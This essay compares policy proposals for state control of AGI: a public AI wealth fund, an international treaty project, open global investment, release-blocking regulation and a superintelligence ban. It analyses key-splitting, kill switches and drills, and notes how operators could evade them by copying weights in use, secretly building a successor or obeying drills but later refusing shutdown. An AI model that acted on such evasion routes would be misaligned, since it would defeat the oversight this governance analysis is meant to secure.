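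More importantly, neither case shows whether a steward that wants to keep control can be made to give it up. Lilienthal encouraged industry, and his successors worked with presidents who wanted private nuclear power. The government gave up little of its strength by selling reactor fuel, because it kept every bomb. The army lost control of the atomic project to civilians in 1946, but the army depended on Congress for money. The Commission did too, and its expansion of bomb production during the Korean War cost $3 billion and was one of the largest federal construction projects in peacetime history.

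## Proposals that make some parts of control permanent and others temporary

The officials who ran the atomic monopoly had little reason to resist its end, but those who control AGI may not be as willing to give up control. For each plan, it helps to ask who could end the state's control, what would then happen to the model weights, and whether control could be ended even if the people in charge resisted.

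### Half of every large AI company

Senator Sanders's bill of June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give a public fund half of every large AI company. Formally, this is a tax that companies pay in shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. If the company later gave employees 10 million new shares, it would owe the fund 10 million more, so new share issues could never dilute the public's half. A company that paid too little would have to raise the fund's stake to 60%.

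The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips inside them or advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI work, so Google would presumably have to split in two.

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put as many representatives as they could on each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners for five years, with Senate approval, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. The board representatives could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The fund would have half the votes, just short of a majority, but many small shareholders in listed companies never vote, so the commissioners would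 probably win most disputes. The fund's stake would therefore amount to state control, unlike the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed.

The bill has no expiry date, but a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote. It does not ban the fund from selling its shares, although some press reports claimed that it did. It provides only that payouts may not require a sale. It also assigns the fund any "gain" from the shares, and investors usually realize gains by selling. Since the commissioners would manage the fund's assets, they could probably sell shares without asking Congress.

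The commissioners might well feel pressure to sell the fund's shares. The bill authorizes yearly payouts of 5% of the fund's value, minus its running costs. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the fund's half would be worth $426 billion, and 5% of that is about $21 billion. A company that reinvests everything it earns pays no dividends, so Congress would have to pay out less or hope that the commissioners sold shares. Although the bill appears to make public control permanent, it may therefore let seven officials return control to private owners without a vote in Congress or a safety review. Requiring Congress to approve any large sale would close this gap.

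The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This would protect the commissioners from political pressure, but voters who disliked their decisions might have to wait five years to replace them. Courts might also strike down this protection, since the Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled against similar limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, for example in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). Without the protection, one president could control half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

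The bill doesn't address model weights, so they would stay with the companies. Commissioners who abused their position would have votes but no decisive capability, so Congress could remove them by changing the law. The bill would add more critics to the board but would otherwise do little to restrain a chief executive who had such a capability.

The bill's stated purpose is mostly to share wealth. Its findings describe AI as a public resource built from humanity's books, songs, computer code and research. If that justifies a public share, the claim has no obvious end date, because the public's contribution doesn't expire. But it justifies only a permanent share of the profits, which non-voting shares could provide.

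The bill also partly answers Kimball's objection that the government would never let companies it owned fail. It bars the commissioners from using the fund's money to rescue an AI company. But Congress could still rescue one with other money, and would have a strong reason to do so if millions of people were receiving payments from the fund.

### An international project with a deadline

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, William MacAskill proposes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Nobody in a member country could train another model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's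 approval.

All this would be an interim arrangement. The members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, and an expert committee could decide whether AGI had been developed. The draft has no rule for what happens if they miss the deadline. The interim terms would presumably continue, which would suit whichever country benefited most from them.

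That country would probably be the United States, which would hold 52% of the shares and could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as passing the technology to private companies, releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes. The United States could block any of these, but it apparently couldn't return AGI to American companies without allied support.

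However, the numbers in the draft don't guarantee this. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders would share 15%, and 10% would be set aside for all countries in good standing. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies wouldn't get votes. If companies bought all of that 23%, or nobody had bought any of it yet, at most 77 of every 100 shares would carry a vote. The United States would then have at least 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) must also agree, which would prevent this. The treaty text omits that condition, but a real treaty would need it.

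The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founding countries. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which can split the key that unlocks the weights. For example, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each country receiving one point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, any two of the countries holding (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) can work out that the key is 7. A more complicated curve can require more countries to combine their points, such as six of nine.

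This protects stored weights better than weights in use. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls a working data centre may be able to copy the weights there. MacAskill would therefore put half the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. If an American president abused the project, foreign governments could stop it even if American courts and soldiers did nothing, but only while the switches still worked and before the president could retaliate with a decisive capability.

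MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept this. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each country could destroy only its own chips. An abusive American government would then keep the half of the computing power on its territory.

Forethought published his note unfinished. He doesn't plan to continue it, and he expects many of its details to be wrong. He worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power and such an unusual form of government. Since first writing the note, he has become more hesitant about having an international project at all. He now thinks it more likely that AI-driven software progress will be relatively muted, and that companies will solve alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right, an interim project would at least be easier to shut down than a permanent one.

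### A national project without a finished exit

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI describe a purely American project, a partnership between the government and the frontier labs that would probably be under the Department of Energy. Most of the specialists they interviewed doubted that the government could run it well from day to day. The government would instead supervise the project and closely watch its security, its control over the AI and its chain of command.

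They want the project to have an economic "offramp", so that capabilities developed in secret could eventually reach ordinary Americans without endangering national security. Their plan is clear about how the project would begin, but it doesn't settle how to build the offramp or how to remove leaders who seem compromised without relying on a mechanism that could itself be compromised. Both are on their list of questions for the project's designers.

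Their funding proposals would make return easier and removal harder. Once the project had a model it could sell securely, the original private investors would receive the profits, which would give them a reason to argue that each model was safe to sell. The government's share of the money would come from "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep if it doesn't spend it within the year. This would protect the project from budget disputes, but the report acknowledges that Congress would give up some of its power over the budget, which had helped keep the atomic officials in check.

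The Harrises warn that a political appointee with a four-year job could end up with more power than any leader in history. They propose building checks long before anyone needs them, including the ability to halt development if oversight is at serious risk of failing. Someone outside the project would need the authority to order that halt, but the Harrises don't specify who.

### A promise never to nationalize

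In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes an alternative to nationalization. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, could forbid unsafe products and even shut down development until a company met its standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

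Bostrom prefers this partly because property law is old and tested, while a special AGI institution would be new. Broad ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the arrangement. He adds that secret government projects can escape democratic control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

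He also argues that global share ownership would be fairer than an American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. An American project in which every citizen had an equal stake would score about 0.96, and he estimates that global share ownership scores 0.90–0.92, so both are extremely unequal. The calculation treats a vote and a share as similar kinds of influence, although rich people can buy more shares but not more votes.

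Bostrom suggests that foreign countries could hold cryptographic keys to make the government's promise believable. Each country would regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, six or more countries could stop them by withholding their messages. Bostrom's keys would mainly protect investors from the state, unlike MacAskill's kill switches, which would protect other countries from an abusive steward.

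Bostrom wants to make it as difficult and costly as possible for any government to take over the AGI company, which would bind later voters to private ownership. The state would also give up the power to take over a company before that company became strong enough to ignore orders.

Bostrom accepts that the model is not a permanent solution. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence, at which point he thinks government may need to change fundamentally. But he gives no procedure for deciding that this period is over, and shareholders with enough keys could resist the decision.

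### Stopping dangerous training

Dario Amodei would also leave AGI in private hands, but he wants the government to be able to intervene before a dangerous model exists. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the proposal would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a well-defined process, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

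Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier framework, called for a power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. Extending that power to training and internal use is important because a company could use a decisive capability without selling it. For example, it might have the model do AI research and gain a long lead before outsiders noticed.

The speed limit addresses that danger directly, because a much stronger model might have to wait for a set period before helping to build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Both measures are voluntary, and Amodei argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, because a single company that defected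 could endanger the public.

Under this plan, officials could stop a model but would never hold its weights. That greatly limits what an abusive steward could do, and a later Congress could repeal the law without recovering any weights. Officials could still abuse the power by blocking one company's model and approving a rival's. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* described a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. The bill would have allowed a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A threshold this high leaves officials less room for favouritism.

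The same draft would effectively have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. In June, without any formal testing, that department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Amodei's November essay proposes letting the states go further than federal law in most areas, which would spread the power more widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. With several regulators, one captured agency couldn't quietly approve everything, but a company would also have more officials to satisfy.

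The plan's main weakness is that companies would keep every model that passed the tests. If the testers missed a decisive capability, the state would depend on the company's willingness to obey. Amodei also has an obvious interest in keeping developers privately owned. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

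### Forbidding everyone to build it

Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI only until a new federal agency had written rules for it, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. People who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

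Their definition of superintelligence is unusually broad. It includes any system that can match human abilities across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would cover AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some models already on sale. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government, which is close to the idea of a decisive capability.

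The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. If every copy were destroyed, nobody would have weights to keep or return, and an abusive steward would have nothing to use. But inspectors can't prove that the last copy of a file is gone, and the officials supervising the destruction could keep one.

The ban in the summary applies to every "person or entity", but it is unclear whether that includes the government. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. If the Pentagon were exempt, a ban on superintelligence would give the state a monopoly on it, with none of the safeguards in the other proposals. The final text should explicitly cover federal agencies.

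Foreign governments would remain free to build superintelligence, though the bill would make it American policy to try to prevent this through international agreements and export controls. If that failed and a rival came close, a later Congress could repeal the ban in a single vote. The United States might then rush into a national project without the checks that the Harrises want in place beforehand.

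The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, Cappelletti reported. Democrats take over in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passes. Amodei's plan and the AI fund face the same obstacle.

| Proposal | Who could end state control | Who would have the weights | Would the exit work against an abusive steward? |
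|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's AI fund | Congress, and perhaps the commissioners by selling shares | The companies | Probably, because the commissioners would hold only votes |
| MacAskill's treaty | Member countries together, with an American veto | Nine founding countries, in encrypted parts | Perhaps, if other countries acted early |
| Gladstone AI's project | Not settled | The project | Unknown, because nobody has designed the exit |
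| Bostrom's model | The host government could drop its rules at any time | The companies, partly abroad | Probably against officials, but not against a company stronger than the state |
| Amodei's plan | Congress | The companies | Probably against officials, but not against a company stronger than the state |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress | Nobody, if destruction succeeded | Yes, unless the government kept a copy |

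### A lasting ban with short-term stewards

A country could combine the most useful parts of these plans. Its law could permanently ban private parties from holding the weights of any model with certain named capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended military networks without human help or guiding a beginner through making a pandemic virus. Companies would keep everything else and could still sell approved services that ran on the government's weights.

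The officials who guarded those weights would serve two-year terms. In many countries, parliament could also dismiss them at any time by a simple majority. The US Congress couldn't, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not reserve for itself the power to dismiss officials who carry out the laws, except by impeachment. In the United States, each official would therefore have to leave after two years unless the Senate confirmed them again. If the president and the Senate couldn't agree on anyone, the weights would pass to another public agency named in advance, so they would never go to a company because of a deadlock.

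Returning a named capability to private owners would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, or 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Since 51 Senate votes could be enough to refuse a steward another term, removing bad officials would be much easier than returning a capability by mistake. Only a constitutional amendment could fully secure the two-thirds rule, and an amendment would be very hard to pass.

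Dividing the key among several people would give the rule some practical force in the meantime. Suppose the president, both parties in Congress, the states and an allied government chose seven people to hold parts of it. Five would have to agree before anyone could run the model on new machines, release its weights or use it to train a successor, so any three could block these actions.

The right number of holders to require depends on whether a conspiracy or a blocked legitimate request would be worse. If five of seven holders must approve a request, and each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,700. But if each holder also independently has a 10% chance of being absent or needlessly obstructive, three or more will block a legitimate request about 2.6% of the time. Requiring all seven would make a conspiracy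 almost impossible, but would block legitimate requests about 52% of the time.

These percentages are invented, and the most doubtful assumption is that the holders are independent. If one president gradually gained influence over all seven appointments, the chance of capture could rise back towards 10%, however many signatures the law required. An allied government would be the hardest holder to capture this way, which is a good reason to include one even though it gives a foreign country some power over American AI.

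The people who ran the data centre might also defeat the design by copying the weights while the model was working, or by secretly using it to build a successor that needed no keys. To prevent this, outside inspectors would have to monitor the chips as well as the stored files. In a crisis, collecting five signatures might take too long. The Harrises found that people below the president hold some authority to launch nuclear weapons so that the response can be quick. Key holders could likewise approve a narrow list of emergency actions in advance, but a steward could then be tempted to keep declaring emergencies.

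The list of banned capabilities would also become outdated quickly as downloadable models caught up, so even a yearly review might be too slow. If removing an item took two thirds of both houses, 34 senators could block the repeal of a pointless ban. It would be better for an item to lapse automatically once equally capable models had been freely available for some months. But an independent body would have to judge whether the models were equally capable, and companies would have a strong incentive to influence that judgment.

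Two-year terms would bring back the short planning horizons that harmed investment in the American railroads, although the next public steward would inherit any security upgrades and the same agency could keep paying for them. Frequent confirmations would also give contractors and former owners regular chances to lobby.

None of these safeguards would stop a steward who could already coerce the key holders or break into their systems, so the country would need them in place while the government's models were still too weak to do either. It could test them with unannounced drills in which the key holders ordered a shutdown and inspectors checked that the machines actually stopped. The drills would show whether the switches worked while there was still time to fix them, but a steward could comply with every drill and still refuse a later shutdown order once it was strong enough to do so.
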